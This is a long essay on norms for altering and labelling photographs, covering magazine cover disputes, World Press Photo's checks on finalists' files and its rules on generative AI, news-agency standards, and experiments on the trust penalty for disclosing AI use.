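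The icon had design problems. At the size of a web picture in the 1990s, the corners of the square disappeared unless the symbol was fairly large. In Europe the "genuine" version already meant that a garment could go in the tumble dryer, and nobody told the campaigners this for half a year. The London branch tried another design, but someone noticed that its opposite was the CBS News logo. The branch invited photographers to download the symbols and jokingly promised "dreadful retribution" to anyone who put the genuine one on a manipulated picture, but it described no real penalty.

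ASMP and the Italian magazine *Airone* adopted Ritchin's icon. Ritchin told Estes that the press discussed the icon a lot but that it "never really caught on in a big way".

### Why the marks failed

Estes leaves the reason open, and the surviving accounts include no survey of editors who rejected the icon, so any explanation has to rely on what people said at the time and on comparisons between countries.

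The number of categories probably didn't decide whether the labels spread. Seven labels did divide the conference, but Ritchin cut them to a single mark, which still didn't spread. Norway and Finland each had only one mark from the start, with no better results.

Many people in the trade doubted that readers would notice a label. Morse told Boyle that some news magazines altered their covers and admitted it in a credit inside, "but who checks?" The London branch praised the *Guardian*'s picture editor for labelling montages scrupulously, though in tiny type. In February 1994 *New York Newsday* ran a front-page composite showing the figure skaters Tonya Harding and Nancy Kerrigan together on the ice. A caption disclosed it, but a speaker at a discussion published by Stanford University objected that readers saw the huge picture before the small caption. Nobody in these accounts measured what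 readers noticed, so this remains conjecture. It is also a better explanation of why labels might do little good than of why most publishers never printed them.

Weak enforcement is better supported by the evidence. The NYU labels were voluntary, and the committee could only hope that the industry would endorse them. Norway had a code and a council, but the council noted in the bus case that such offences don't usually lead to complaints. A misleading picture of a bus doesn't injure anyone in particular, so editors had to police themselves. Finland's press council was lenient when complaints did arrive. In January 2007 the tabloid *Iltalehti* combined several men, including the former president Martti Ahtisaari, in a single unlabelled picture on the steps of the opera house. The council cleared the paper because it considered the editing obvious, and Mäenpää reports that every ruling the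 council had made on press pictures had favoured the publisher. In terms of the decision rule, a publisher who left out the mark faced a low chance of a complaint and a small penalty if one came.

Publishers also had little to gain. Weisgrau said that photographers wanted "this protection", but photographers did not control how their pictures were published. The icon's known supporters were mostly organisations of photographers and journalists, and *Airone* is the only magazine Ritchin named. *Agderposten*'s editor admitted that a label would have spared his paper the complaint, but argued that the word "montage" would not have told ordinary readers what the photographer had done and would have left them unsure about the point of the picture. Some of the Finnish professionals dismissed labels as "explaining", which a good picture shouldn't need. These remarks show that some editors saw drawbacks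 to labelling, but we can only guess whether a label ever lost a publisher readers or sales.

For American news pictures, the strongest explanation is that the ban on alteration left nothing to label. The Associated Press and the NPPA had both adopted their rules before the NYU committee existed. When the British campaigners looked abroad for support, they found that bodies like the NPPA opposed any manipulation of hard news pictures and so "haven't had [the] problem". A symbol for altered news photographs would have embarrassed an editor who had promised never to alter one. Norwegian editors have reacted similarly to AI. Torgersen's *AI images are not fake photographs* recounts how the broadcaster NRK illustrated a short item on electricity prices in 2022 with an AI-generated picture of power lines. After people objected, NRK replaced it with a stock photograph, although the AI image had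 documented nothing and a label would have been easy to add.

The ban can't explain why labels failed on feature pages and in magazines, where editors allowed much more editing and so had more to label. In Mäenpää's survey, 64% of the magazine staff who answered the question said their magazine did not normally tell readers about picture editing. The ban wasn't complete everywhere either, since 45% of the newspaper staff said their paper sometimes combined parts of several pictures in news or reportage photographs. Finland in 2007 evidently had neither a strict ban nor a working label, which suggests that a label can fail without a ban to replace it. Labels more likely failed there because the risk was low and the benefit small.

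### "Photo illustration" and "Photo Vero"

One label from this period, the credit "photo illustration", survived. The *New York Times* rules reproduced by Photocritic International require it whenever a photograph serves the purpose of a commissioned drawing, such as illustrating an idea or showing how a device works. Staff must use the credit for collages, montages and digitally altered photographs, and for scenes in which they have artificially arranged people or things. Portraits and still lifes, such as pictures of food or shoes, are exempt. The credit is much broader than the NYU committee's label of the same name, which covered only arranged scenes and put composites in a separate category.

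The credit probably lasted because publishers could use it easily. It uses ordinary words, so readers didn't have to learn a symbol, and it fits where the photographer's name already goes. It also applies mostly to pictures that publishers are happy to call constructed. An editor can readily label a commissioned collage about inflation, but labeling a news picture from which a man has been removed would mean admitting wrongdoing. In a newspaper that bans alteration, the credit marks the pictures exempt from the ban.

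In "Photo Vero", a Nieman Reports article from about 2007, the photographer Frank Van Riper described this labelling as common practice but gave no figures. After the Walski and Detrich cases, he feared that readers who learned of one dishonest photographer would assume there were many more. He proposed that news outlets add "Photo Vero", or just "PV", to the caption or credit of each news photograph to certify that nobody had manipulated it beyond darkroom-style changes. He took the idea from the Italian photojournalist Gianni Berengo Gardin, who had been stamping the backs of his prints with "Vera Fotografia" (true photography) and a statement that he had not corrected, modified or invented the image on a computer.

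Marking the genuine pictures solves one problem with the not-a-lens icon, because the labeling falls to people who have something good to disclose. But anyone can type "PV", and Detrich could have put it under every one of his doctored pictures. Van Riper conceded that his proposal was like asking every journalist to affirm their own honesty, since nobody would say otherwise in print. He hoped only that it would put more pressure on people tempted by small edits. Ritchin has since made a similar proposal in Blind's *Fred Ritchin On AI*, where he said credits might read "Journalistic photograph by" followed by the photographer's name. He also wants penalties for people who mislabel their images. Signed camera files, a later invention, are meant to support the same claim with evidence that someone else can check.

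## Magazine covers, fashion and advertising: where retouching became normal

Fashion and lifestyle magazines used the same software as newspapers and treated retouching as ordinary production work. Simon Barnett, *Newsweek*'s director of photography, told Ricchiardi in 2007 that art directors at major magazines had "forgotten how and when to say 'enough'" and were polishing pictures until they looked plastic or became inaccurate. The picture professionals in Campbell's study had no policies for fashion or staged portraits, and said the prevailing attitude in fashion was that anything goes.

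### What magazine editors would change

Reaves, the journalism professor who had commented on the pyramid cover, interviewed editors at 13 magazines for *Digital alteration of photographs in consumer magazines* (1991). All of them refused to alter news photographs digitally, but they disagreed about features and covers, largely depending on the kind of magazine they edited.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (Fahmy, Fosdick and Johnson, 2005) reports that Reaves later asked visual editors about the same computer alteration in different kinds of picture. The editors tolerated it least in a spot-news photograph, more in a feature photograph and most in a photo illustration, so they were judging the picture's category as much as the edit. That is reasonable, but the person who wants a change often also decides the picture's category.

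In September 2003, Fahmy and colleagues emailed a survey to the members of the American Society of Magazine Editors, the industry's leading association, and 210 replied, about 27% of those reached. About 40% of the respondents worked at fashion, home or lifestyle magazines, and only 7% at news or finance titles. When asked about altering or enhancing an image to make it clearer or more readable, 39% of respondents said they would and 5% said never. The average answer corresponded to "rarely".

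The respondents also rated six kinds of change from 0 (strongly disagree with making it) to 10 (strongly agree). The table compares their ratings with the Associated Press's 1990 policy.

| Change to a photograph | Magazine editors' average rating | Under AP's news policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting colour | 7.15 | Allowed if minimal |
| Removing distractions | 5.50 | Forbidden |
| Dodging and burning | 5.50 | Allowed |
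| Erasing blemishes | 5.11 | Forbidden |
| Lightening or darkening skin | 3.74 | Allowed only as minor toning |
| Combining images | 2.79 | Forbidden |

The magazine editors rated removing a distraction the same as dodging and burning, so they evidently did not share the news trade's distinction between toning a picture and taking something out of it. AP photographers dodge and burn routinely, but Contreras lost his contract for removing a distraction. The magazine editors did have limits, since few of them liked combining images. They also disagreed widely on every item.

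Respondents at news and finance magazines were the least willing to make these six changes, averaging 3.64, against 5.53 at fashion, home and lifestyle magazines. Whether a magazine had a code of ethics made no measurable difference. The news figure comes from about 15 people. Nearly all the respondents had jobs that mostly involve editing words, so the survey is better evidence of magazine editors' general attitudes than of what their art departments did.

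Fahmy and colleagues then asked how magazines should inform readers. On average, the editors gave 6.46 out of 10 to printing the credit "photo illustration" beside altered pictures only, and 6.27 to giving no indication and relying on the magazine's reputation. "Photation marks", a proposed equivalent of quotation marks that would frame an undoctored photograph, scored 4.69. One respondent thought news magazines might need such marks, but that they would have no bearing on a cover picture of "a lovely cake".

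Fosdick and Fahmy write in *Epistemic honesty and the default assumption that photos are true* that most magazine editors rely on readers to assume an unlabeled photograph is not significantly altered. Yet the editors in the 2003 survey liked saying nothing about alterations almost as much as labeling them.

The *New York Times* had a version of this problem within a single company. Its rules exempted portraits and still lifes from the credit, so readers could not tell a retouched portrait from an untouched one. In 2009 the paper sent all its freelance photographers a memo reminding them that its ban on unauthorised alteration applied to every section, including the magazine. Photo Editor's *nytimes reminds freelance photographers no unauthorized alteration of photos* (2009) reprinted the memo and linked it to Edgar Martins, a freelancer whose pictures for the magazine had included a digitally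 mirrored building under construction.

The blog's editor thought the exemptions were part of the problem, because photographers who saw altered portraits in the magazine might conclude that the paper was not very strict. A commenter who had worked on portraits for the magazine described being told to restore the unretouched files but being allowed to remove light stands and cords. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the memo, which prohibited alteration everywhere and then quoted a rule with exceptions.

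### O. J. Simpson and Martha Stewart

Magazine covers were harder to classify than war photographs or pictures of cakes. Editors used them to report the news but also to sell the magazine, and had long commissioned paintings and collages for them.

In June 1994 the Los Angeles police released a mug shot of O. J. Simpson, the former American football star arrested for the murders of his former wife and her friend. *Time* gave the artist Matt Mahurin a few hours to turn it into a cover. He darkened Simpson's skin and stubble, blurred the contours of his face and lightened the background, according to The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For 'Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994). *Newsweek* ran the original mug shot on its cover the same week.

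*Time* disclosed the change on its contents page but not on the cover. Readers could also compare the cover with the original mug shot, which appeared at the start of the story. Merrill McLoughlin, co-editor of *U.S. News & World Report*, told *The Seattle Times* that if *Time* alone had used the picture, the public would probably have taken it for the real one. Mahurin had made many *Time* covers in the same style, including one of Kim Il Sung two weeks before, and the managing editor had not expected trouble. But this time anyone at a news-stand could see the original beside the altered version.

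Much of the anger was about race. Sheila Stainback, vice president of the National Association of Black Journalists, asked why Simpson had to be darker and thought the cover played into a portrayal of Black men as menacing. The managing editor, Jim Gaines, replied in Time's *To Our Readers* (1994), two weeks after the first criticism was reported. He denied any racial intent and regretted the offence, but defended the picture as art made "with no sacrifice to truth". He wrote that the cover's fault, if it had one, was that readers couldn't immediately tell it was a photo illustration.

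Like Garrett when he defended the pyramids cover, Gaines judged the alteration by whether he thought it misled anyone. But this alteration affected how guilty a man awaiting trial looked, and Gaines conceded that some readers thought it implied guilt. Critical Media Project's *OJ Simpson Magazine Covers* reports that *Time* later withdrew the issue and replaced it with the unaltered photograph. Gaines doesn't mention a withdrawal in his letter, so that detail is doubtful.

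*Time*'s practice changed little. In March 2007 its cover showed a photograph of Ronald Reagan with a tear added to his cheek. On an inside page, the magazine credited the photographer and the artist who had added the tear. A spokesman told Ricchiardi that readers were used to finding cover credits there.

*Newsweek* had its own dispute in March 2005 over a cover of the businesswoman Martha Stewart, who was about to leave prison after serving five months for lying to federal investigators. The cover showed her stepping through a curtain, but the body belonged to a model photographed separately in a Los Angeles studio. The credit on page three, as the Museum of Hoaxes quotes it, labelled the picture a photo illustration and listed a separate photographer for the "head shot", so a careful reader could have worked out that it was a composite.

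Lynn Staley, an assistant managing editor, first argued that anyone familiar with Stewart's situation would know the picture was not a photograph, according to CBS News' *Martha Stewart Gets A New Body*. That was a fair point about the pose, since Stewart could hardly have left prison for a photo shoot, but not about her figure. The headline described her as "thinner", and the model's slim body looked like proof. Staley later agreed that the magazine should have been more careful and perhaps used an image nobody could mistake for a real picture, according to CNN Money's *Martha's face, model's body on Newsweek* (2005).

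The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) called the cover "a major ethical breach". Its president, Bob Gould, said that a mention on page three was not fair disclosure, while the chair of its ethics committee, John Long, said no caption could make up for a visual lie (NPPA, 2005). A prominent notice on the cover would satisfy Gould's objection but not Long's, which would rule out the picture altogether.

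*Newsweek* chose to print a notice. Barnett told Ricchiardi that when the magazine used a photo illustration on its cover, the credit would now appear there too. Slattery and Ugland, in *Digital Editing*, describe the new policy slightly differently, as requiring bylines on all cover photographs. They welcomed it but wanted every published photograph to carry a tag saying how it was edited, with the original available online. They warned that if only altered pictures had tags, readers might treat the tag as a "scarlet letter" and dismiss a picture that was essentially true.

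The Stewart dispute hardened the norm slightly by making *Newsweek*'s disclosure rule clearer. It didn't bring magazine covers under the ban on alteration, and none of these accounts reports that anyone at either magazine lost a job. *Newsweek* had already been criticized for straightening the teeth of Bobbi McCaughey, the mother of septuplets, on a 1997 cover, and that criticism evidently didn't prevent the Stewart cover. In terms of the decision rule, exposure was likely for such famous faces, but the penalty was mostly a week of bad publicity.

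### What readers accept

Readers seem to make a similar distinction between news and other pictures. Wilson reports in *Digital Ethics in an age of instantaneous publication* that readers in Edgar Huang's 2001 study were much less accepting of alterations to hard-news photographs. They wanted to know when someone had altered a picture, and they worried that once editors started making changes, nobody could tell where they would stop.

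Wilson's survey of 829 people, recruited largely through journalism groups, suggests that the visibility of an edit also matters. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, 36% of the professionals accepted the decision by *The Atlantic*'s website to blur the face of a man who had lost his legs. Only 18% accepted the *New York Daily News*'s decision to hide a woman's broken bones without leaving a visible trace. The two edits differed in other ways, so visibility may not fully explain the gap. Many respondents also had professional reasons to care, so these percentages don't describe the general public.

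*Do readers believe what they see?* (Oriez, 2009) surveyed a random sample of the public. Respondents largely agreed with the profession about which changes were acceptable, although they were less tolerant of dodging and burning. Many greatly overestimated how often their local newspaper made drastic changes to news pictures. Respondents' familiarity with editing software did not correlate with their trust in the pictures.

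Yao, Perlmutter and Liu (2017), in *What are Shaping the Ethical Bottom Line?*, identified three main influences on young readers' acceptance of altered news images: how common the readers thought alteration was, how credible they found the media, and their own knowledge and use of Photoshop. The third doesn't necessarily conflict with Oriez's result, because a person can learn to see editing as normal without trusting a newspaper any more or less.

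The link with perceived prevalence matters for disclosure norms because readers who think everyone alters pictures may mind it less, which could lead to tacit acceptance. But the two beliefs could be correlated for other reasons. People who see nothing wrong with editing may assume that others do it too, and people who retouch their own photographs may both notice more editing and object to it less. Comparing different readers at one time also can't show whether any of them has changed. To detect drift, researchers would need to put the same questions to similar groups over many years. To test the cause, they could give some readers a higher estimate of how common alteration is and compare their tolerance with that of other readers.

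Oriez's findings also count against a simple version of the drift argument, in which people accept alteration once they believe it is common. The public sample overestimated how common drastic editing was, yet it was no more lenient than the profession. This was one sample from 2009, however, and its members may have been more lenient than an earlier public was.

The contrast between news and advertising has persisted into the era of generative AI. Ho and Skarratt (2026), in *The Ethics of Seeing*, showed 709 adults three genuine, unedited pictures, one each in a news, advertising and social media setting. They told some participants that the pictures were unedited, others that they were Photoshopped and the rest that they were AI-generated. Participants judged altered images least acceptable in news, and the AI description caused the most ethical concern. The descriptions reduced acceptance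 mainly because people thought an altered picture departed further from the truth.

Since the groups saw the same pictures, the descriptions must have caused the difference. The comparison between settings is less certain because each setting had its own picture. Still, the experiment suggests that people hold editors to a stricter standard in news than in advertising, even when they know the pictures in both were altered.

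### Labels on retouched bodies

Several legislatures decided that this relaxed attitude to retouched advertising was harmful. Israel passed a law in 2012 that requires a notice on advertisements edited to make a model look thinner. Since October 2017, France has required the words "Photographie retouchée" on commercial photographs edited to make a model's figure thinner or thicker. French advertisers must include the label or risk a fine of €37,500 or up to 30% of the cost of the advertisement, whichever is higher.

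Norway's law covers more kinds of retouching than the French rule, which concerns only the figure. Since July 2022, advertisements in Norway have needed a standard label if anyone has altered a person's body shape, size or skin, according to the Norwegian Consumer Authority. The rule also applies to influencers' commercial posts. But all three laws, like New York's newer law on synthetic performers, cover only advertising, so a magazine can slim the person on its own cover without a label.

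These labels have a different purpose from the marks that Ritchin and the British journalists proposed. In Barne- og familiedepartementet's *Endringer i markedsføringsloven mv. (merking av retusjert reklame)* (2021), Norway's ministry for children and families said it wanted to reduce the pressure to look a certain way that comes from idealised people in advertising. The consumer authority expects the label to remind viewers, especially children, that the body is not real, and also hopes that advertisers will retouch less. The second aim depends on a label penalty, where an advertiser who would be embarrassed to admit retouching can publish an unretouched picture instead.

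The advertiser can also retouch the picture without disclosing it. Seven months after the law took effect, some brands were using the round label, but it was "nowhere to be seen" on influencers' feeds, Zubi (2023) wrote in *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, an article on the influencer-marketing site CORQ. CORQ also reported that the authority was investigating complaints but had not yet fined anyone.

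Zubi raised the possibility that influencers had stopped editing their commercial pictures, but a feed without labels would look the same if they were editing without disclosing it. Her observation is therefore not a measure of compliance. Distinguishing honest influencers from evasive ones would require the original files, or a comparison of their faces in advertisements with their faces elsewhere. The early absence of fines suggests that influencers who did not disclose their edits had little to fear at first.

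Even full compliance with these laws might not help viewers. Ho and Skarratt measured whether people approved of an altered picture, whereas the laws address how viewers feel about themselves. In experiments by the Australian psychologist Marika Tiggemann and her colleagues, labels on fashion advertisements generally did not make women more satisfied with their bodies. When a label named the altered body parts, women who often compared their appearance with other people's felt worse.

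## Picture contests and agencies: toning, phone cameras and generative AI

News photographers may not slim a body or clone out a bystander, but most codes let them tone a picture with "minor" changes to its brightness, contrast and colour. The picture professionals Campbell questioned in 2014 thought there would never be a clear line between "minor" and "excessive" toning. Newsrooms can leave that judgment to an editor, but contest juries have had to make it for hundreds of finalists, and they now face a similar one about AI tools.

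### Why "excessive" resists definition

Toning is harder to limit by rule than adding or removing objects, because brightness and colour change by degrees. A precise limit would have to be a number, and no single number would suit every scene. The same adjustment might reveal a face in one photograph and turn dusk into daylight in another. Campbell's respondents gave weight to how the photographer had seen the scene, which nobody else can check. Extreme cases are easier to judge, as when the *Charlotte Observer* fired Patrick Schneider in 2006 for turning the brownish sky behind a fireman bright orange.

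The photo-processing lab 10b offered a more precise definition, under which only "moving" pixels, meaning replacing or cloning them, counts as manipulation. By that definition, no toning would count, even darkening a corner until a bystander can no longer be seen.

The codes also allow one drastic change, the conversion of a colour photograph to black and white. TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* reports that Francesco Zizola won a prize in the 2016 contest with a black-and-white series about migrants, and a prize in another contest with the same work in colour. He said colours can distract viewers from the main focus. Contreras had given a similar reason for cloning out a colleague's camera, an edit that led AP to stop working with him. If editors judged alterations by how much of the picture changed, they could hardly defend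 treating Contreras more harshly than Zizola.

### No untouched original

Campbell's deeper objection is that nobody can measure toning against an unprocessed picture, because a digital camera doesn't produce one. Its sensor measures how much light reaches each point but cannot distinguish colours. A mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers the sensor, so each point records only one of the three colours, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring points. In Campbell's illustration, four neighbours have values of 38, 42, 44 and 36, so the software gives the point between them their average:

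(38 + 42 + 44 + 36) / 4 = 40.

Each point needs three colour values and the camera measures one, so software computes two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture.

A raw file stores only the sensor's measurements, so a converter has to set the white balance, contrast and noise reduction before anyone can see a picture. Photographers who save JPEG files leave those choices to the camera's built-in software, which varies by manufacturer and model. Two cameras can therefore give the same scene different colours, and neither version is unprocessed. Campbell concludes that the picture in the camera can no longer serve as the authentic original.

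This is a strong argument against the idea that one version of a photograph has the true colours, but a much weaker one against the ban on adding or removing objects. The averaged value of 40 comes from light that reached neighbouring points, and such averaging will not turn one flare into three, as Hajj did. A raw file is also a fixed record, even though viewing it requires software, so a checker can compare it with the published picture. Campbell himself wanted photographers to keep the unmodified file alongside the edited one.

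### World Press Photo starts checking files

In 2009 World Press Photo added a rule to its contest against altering content. The rule permitted only retouching that "conforms to currently accepted standards in the industry". The jury was the final judge of those standards and could request the original file. But nobody researched what the standards were until Campbell did in 2014.

The organisation disqualified Stepan Rudik, a third-prize winner, in 2010 because a detail was missing from his picture. He had also corrected the colour, straightened the frame and darkened its edges, but Campbell notes that none of this counted against him. PhotoShelter's *World Press Photo Eliminates 20 Percent of Images for Manipulation* (2015) says the missing detail was a foot in the background, which disappeared because of excessive burning (darkening). Campbell says only that an object was removed. If PhotoShelter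 is right, Rudik broke the ban on removing objects by using a technique that every code permits.

The dispute over Paul Hansen's World Press Photo of the Year for 2012 was purely about toning. A forensic examination found that he had not manipulated the picture, but critics still called it "overcooked" and doubted that it showed the scene accurately. The rules gave the jury no way to resolve that complaint. From the 2014 contest onward, World Press Photo had an independent expert compare every finalist's entry with the raw or unretouched file and report any differences to the jury.

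World Press Photo disqualified 8% of the finalists after the first comparison. Jury member David Guttenfelder told the British Journal of Photography that he was surprised and "more than a little bit disappointed" (*Eight percent of final World Press Photo entries were manipulated and disqualified*). Imaging Resource's *World Press Photo announces 2014 winner, 8% of finalists disqualified for manipulating* (2014) reports that the jury's chair, Gary Knight, was distressed because so much of the processing was "absolutely unnecessary" and "materially minute".

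In 2015 the jury rejected 20 entries, about 20% of those in the penultimate round. The sports stories category lost so many that the jury awarded two prizes instead of three. Mark Baker, an AP photo editor who chaired the sports jury, told TIME that photographers "still haven't fully comprehended how strict the rules are". Nina Berman put more of the responsibility on the profession. In an article discussed in All About Photo's *What happened at the World Press Photo contest*, she called for transparent, widely accepted processing standards and suggested showing the media some of the disqualified pictures.

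According to World Press Photo's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016), 12 of the 20 rejected entries contained cloning, which photographers should have known was forbidden. The other eight had toning problems, but the contest's rules had never specified how much toning was allowed.

### A rule about what disappears

World Press Photo rewrote both rules for 2016 and dropped the reference to industry standards. One rule forbade altering content by "adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people and/or objects". The other allowed toning unless it hid or eliminated backgrounds, objects or people, or changed hues so much that "the processed colors diverge from the original colors".

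The first limit on toning was an improvement because a juror could check whether something had disappeared instead of judging how strong the toning was. The second limit relied on "original colors", which Campbell had said did not exist. The analysts could only compare an entry's colours with those in the file the photographer supplied.

Excluding an entry for toning required at least five of the jury's seven votes. World Press Photo (2017) had the impression that juries were becoming stricter about colour. Cloning needed much less debate. In 2016 photographers had 36 hours to respond to the analysts' findings, but World Press Photo announced in its *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018) that clear cases of cloning would now be excluded automatically, without a chance to respond.

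The toning rule became vaguer again. By the 2019 contest it covered only changes that "significantly alter content", and the jury decided which changes were significant, according to World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2019 Photo Contest* (2019). Under the 2026 rules, which keep that wording, the organisation still excludes entries with added or removed content, and the jury still debates the toning cases.

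The table combines these reports with World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2020 Photo Contest* (2020) and World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024).

| Contest | Entries examined | Excluded for adding or removing content | Excluded for toning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 12 | 8 |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 22 |
| 2017 | 169 | 14 | 16 |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 | 4 |
| 2019 | Files requested for 440 | 32 photographers | 2 photographers |
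| 2020 | Files requested for 341 | 27 photographers | 6 photographers |
| 2024 | 141 | 9 | 29 |

In 2016 the organisation also recorded four exclusions for changed hues, which may overlap with the 22. In years for which the number of examined entries is available, analysts and juries excluded between 15% (2018) and 27% (2024) of them. Compliance among finalists evidently did not improve much in a decade, although the organisation published its rules with video examples and told entrants that it would ask for their files.

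These rates overstate how often photographers altered individual pictures, because a story could contain up to ten photographs and one altered frame was enough to exclude it. Finalists also aren't typical of news photographers, since juries choose striking pictures, and heavy toning can make them so. Most of the cloned-out elements were tiny, such as marks on skin or spots of reflected light. Some photographers apologised and said they had sent a version meant for a gallery. The organisation's managing director, Lars Boering, told TIME that he understood the mistake, but that such photographers had "better be careful" when sending work to news outlets.

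World Press Photo reverses the usual balance in the decision rule p × S, combining a high chance of exposure with a mild penalty. AP was unlikely to catch a small edit but ended a career when it did. The contest examines the entries that could win, so an edit in one of them is likely to be found. A photographer excluded for the first time loses a possible prize, and a second exclusion brings a five-year ban.

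Habit or carelessness is a more likely explanation than deliberate cheating, because someone who edits a picture to win this contest will probably lose because of the edit. Several of the cloned pictures also repeated examples from the guidance video. Such a habit should worry news editors, because a photographer who removes small distractions from contest entries may also do it in everyday work that nobody compares with the original file.

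Exclusions for toning also varied widely, from 2 photographers in 2019 to 29 entries in 2024. The pictures and the judging system differed between those years, but the rule was much the same, and a swing this large suggests that the limit on toning depends heavily on who is on the jury.

### AI tools in the contest

World Press Photo had planned to accept AI-generated images in the 2024 contest's Open Format category, which took experimental work. The category's 2023 winner, Mohamed Mahdy, had combined found photographs with his own in collages, according to PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023). Photographers objected, and within days the organisation extended its ban on AI-generated images to Open Format, in *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories* (2023), dated 20 November. The ban covered both fully generated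 images and generative fill, in which software generates content for a selected part of a photograph.

World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* no longer includes the Open Format category and requires every photograph to be "made with a camera". Any use of generative fill means automatic disqualification. Photographers may use other AI-powered tools if these do not significantly change the whole image, "introduce new information to the image" or remove information that the camera captured.

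| Tool or setting | 2026 contest rule |
|---|---|
| Fully generated images and generative fill | Forbidden |
| AI enlarging, such as Adobe Super Resolution or Topaz Photo AI | Forbidden |
| AI noise reduction (Denoise), automatic colour and contrast, object selection | Allowed "up to a limited extent" |
| Phone pictures in standard mode | Allowed |
| Phone pictures in HDR, portrait or panorama mode, or with creative lighting effects | Forbidden |

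"New information" is a reasonable test for generative fill, but it is hard to apply to milder tools because all colour photography includes values that software has estimated. The organisation bans AI enlarging because it uses generative models, which can supply detail learned from other pictures. Simple averaging uses only light from the scene. Denoise, which removes the speckle common in low-light photographs, falls between AI enlarging and simple averaging.

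In 2024 the jury excluded two entries for heavy use of Denoise, on the grounds that the tool adds new information at its maximum setting. Lower settings were acceptable, but the organisation gave no figure for the limit, so photographers face the same uncertainty they had over "excessive" toning.

Phones make checking harder. Entrants must email the unedited picture directly from the phone, along with at least three frames taken before it and three after. Comparing these files lets the analysts detect changes made after the phone saved the picture, but not earlier processing by the phone's software. Banning particular modes excludes the most obvious processing, such as HDR, which merges several exposures, but the contest has to accept whatever other processing the manufacturer treats as standard.

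### The agencies and the Princess of Wales

The news agencies drew a similar distinction. *How news organisations decide whether a photo is 'too edited'* (University of South Wales, 2024), by the photojournalism lecturer Andy Pearsall, sets out several of their standards as of March 2024. AP would not transmit AI-generated images "suspected or proven to be false depictions of reality". It made an exception for an AI illustration or artwork that was itself the subject of a news story, if the caption clearly labelled it. The French agency AFP forbade staging or editing that gave a "misleading or false picture of events".

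Getty allowed minor colour adjustments and the removal of dust and red eye, but prohibited "extreme" changes to colour or light. World Press Photo does not let photographers remove reflected light spots, and red eye is a reflection of the flash, so Getty was apparently a little more lenient.

Reuters' list of permitted and forbidden Photoshop tools was unusually precise, but Campbell noticed in 2014 that it did not mention newer tools such as Content-Aware Fill, which makes it much easier to replace part of a picture. A list of tools needs constant revision, whereas a ban on adding or removing anything already covers generative fill because it applies to the result, whatever the software.

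In March 2024 several agencies withdrew a family photograph of the Princess of Wales and her children that they had already accepted for distribution. Agencies withdraw a picture by issuing a "kill order", which immediately stops its distribution. Pearsall explains that the withdrawal meant only that someone had retouched the photograph more than the agencies' standards allowed, not that it was fake or AI-generated.

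The case shows that the ban extended even to a posed portrait, a type of picture that magazines routinely retouch, when it was not evidence of a disputed event. Pearsall justifies this by arguing that family portraits of public figures become historical documents. The agencies applied much the same threshold as AP had to Contreras, since they did not excuse the editing because the altered detail was minor or because there was no obvious lie. But they had distributed the picture before withdrawing it, so their initial checks had failed, as Reuters' had with Hajj.

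### Where the line is now

Generative AI has not changed the rules on adding or removing content. World Press Photo forbids the same five kinds of alteration in 2026 as in 2016, and it abandoned the one exception it had planned for AI images. Its rules for the 2027 contest still prohibit generative fill and fully generated images, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

Permitted edits have changed more than prohibited ones. Photographers may now use AI to reduce noise, balance colours and select the parts of a picture they want to adjust, within limits set by the organisation and jury. The norm has therefore hardened for changes to objects, which now lead to automatic exclusion, while everything else remains a matter of judgement. If the norm erodes, it will most likely start with these judgement calls, because permitted tools can change pictures more as they improve, even if the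 rules stay the same.

There is little evidence about whether entrants comply with the AI ban. In 2024 the contest's forensic team examined three Open Format entries flagged as possibly AI-generated and cleared all three. But the contest did not routinely check that category for manipulation, and image generators have improved since. Comparing a finalist's entry with the original file should still catch generative fill, provided the photographer supplies a genuine file.

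## What experiments show about the cost of admitting AI use

World Press Photo can require finalists to send their original files, but a reader, client or teacher usually has to rely on the maker to admit AI use. Researchers measure the label penalty for admitting it by showing people the same work with and without a disclosure. They have found a penalty in most settings, though its size varies a lot, and none in a few.

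### Trust in the person who discloses

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran the 13 trust experiments mentioned earlier, with more than 5,000 participants by the university's count. According to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell when people disclosed that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the output.

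There is less evidence on whether disclosing AI use reduces sales than on whether it reduces trust. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes research in which disclosure lowered advertisements' click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, with a stronger effect for handmade products.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector. Ober gives no figure for the extra loss. The result supports honesty less than it seems to, because it compares disclosure with certain exposure, and a person who stays silent faces only a chance of exposure. If, for example, exposure reduced trust one and a half times as much as disclosure did, the decision rule would still favour silence unless the chance of exposure were above about two thirds.

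Saying nothing about AI may also put readers off if they suspect an outlet of using it, even when it hasn't. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image, and labelled some of the AI images. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, but demand was about 10 percentage points lower among participants who thought the image was AI-made. Many participants suspected the real photograph, and demand was lower among them too. The experiment did not assign these beliefs, so participants who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI.

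### Belief in the content

The most representative sample comes from Britain. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 adults from a random sample of addresses an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

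The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the range. It also reduced interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no measurable effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation. These results cover one topic and a single reading, and some participants may have been reacting to ChatGPT in particular.

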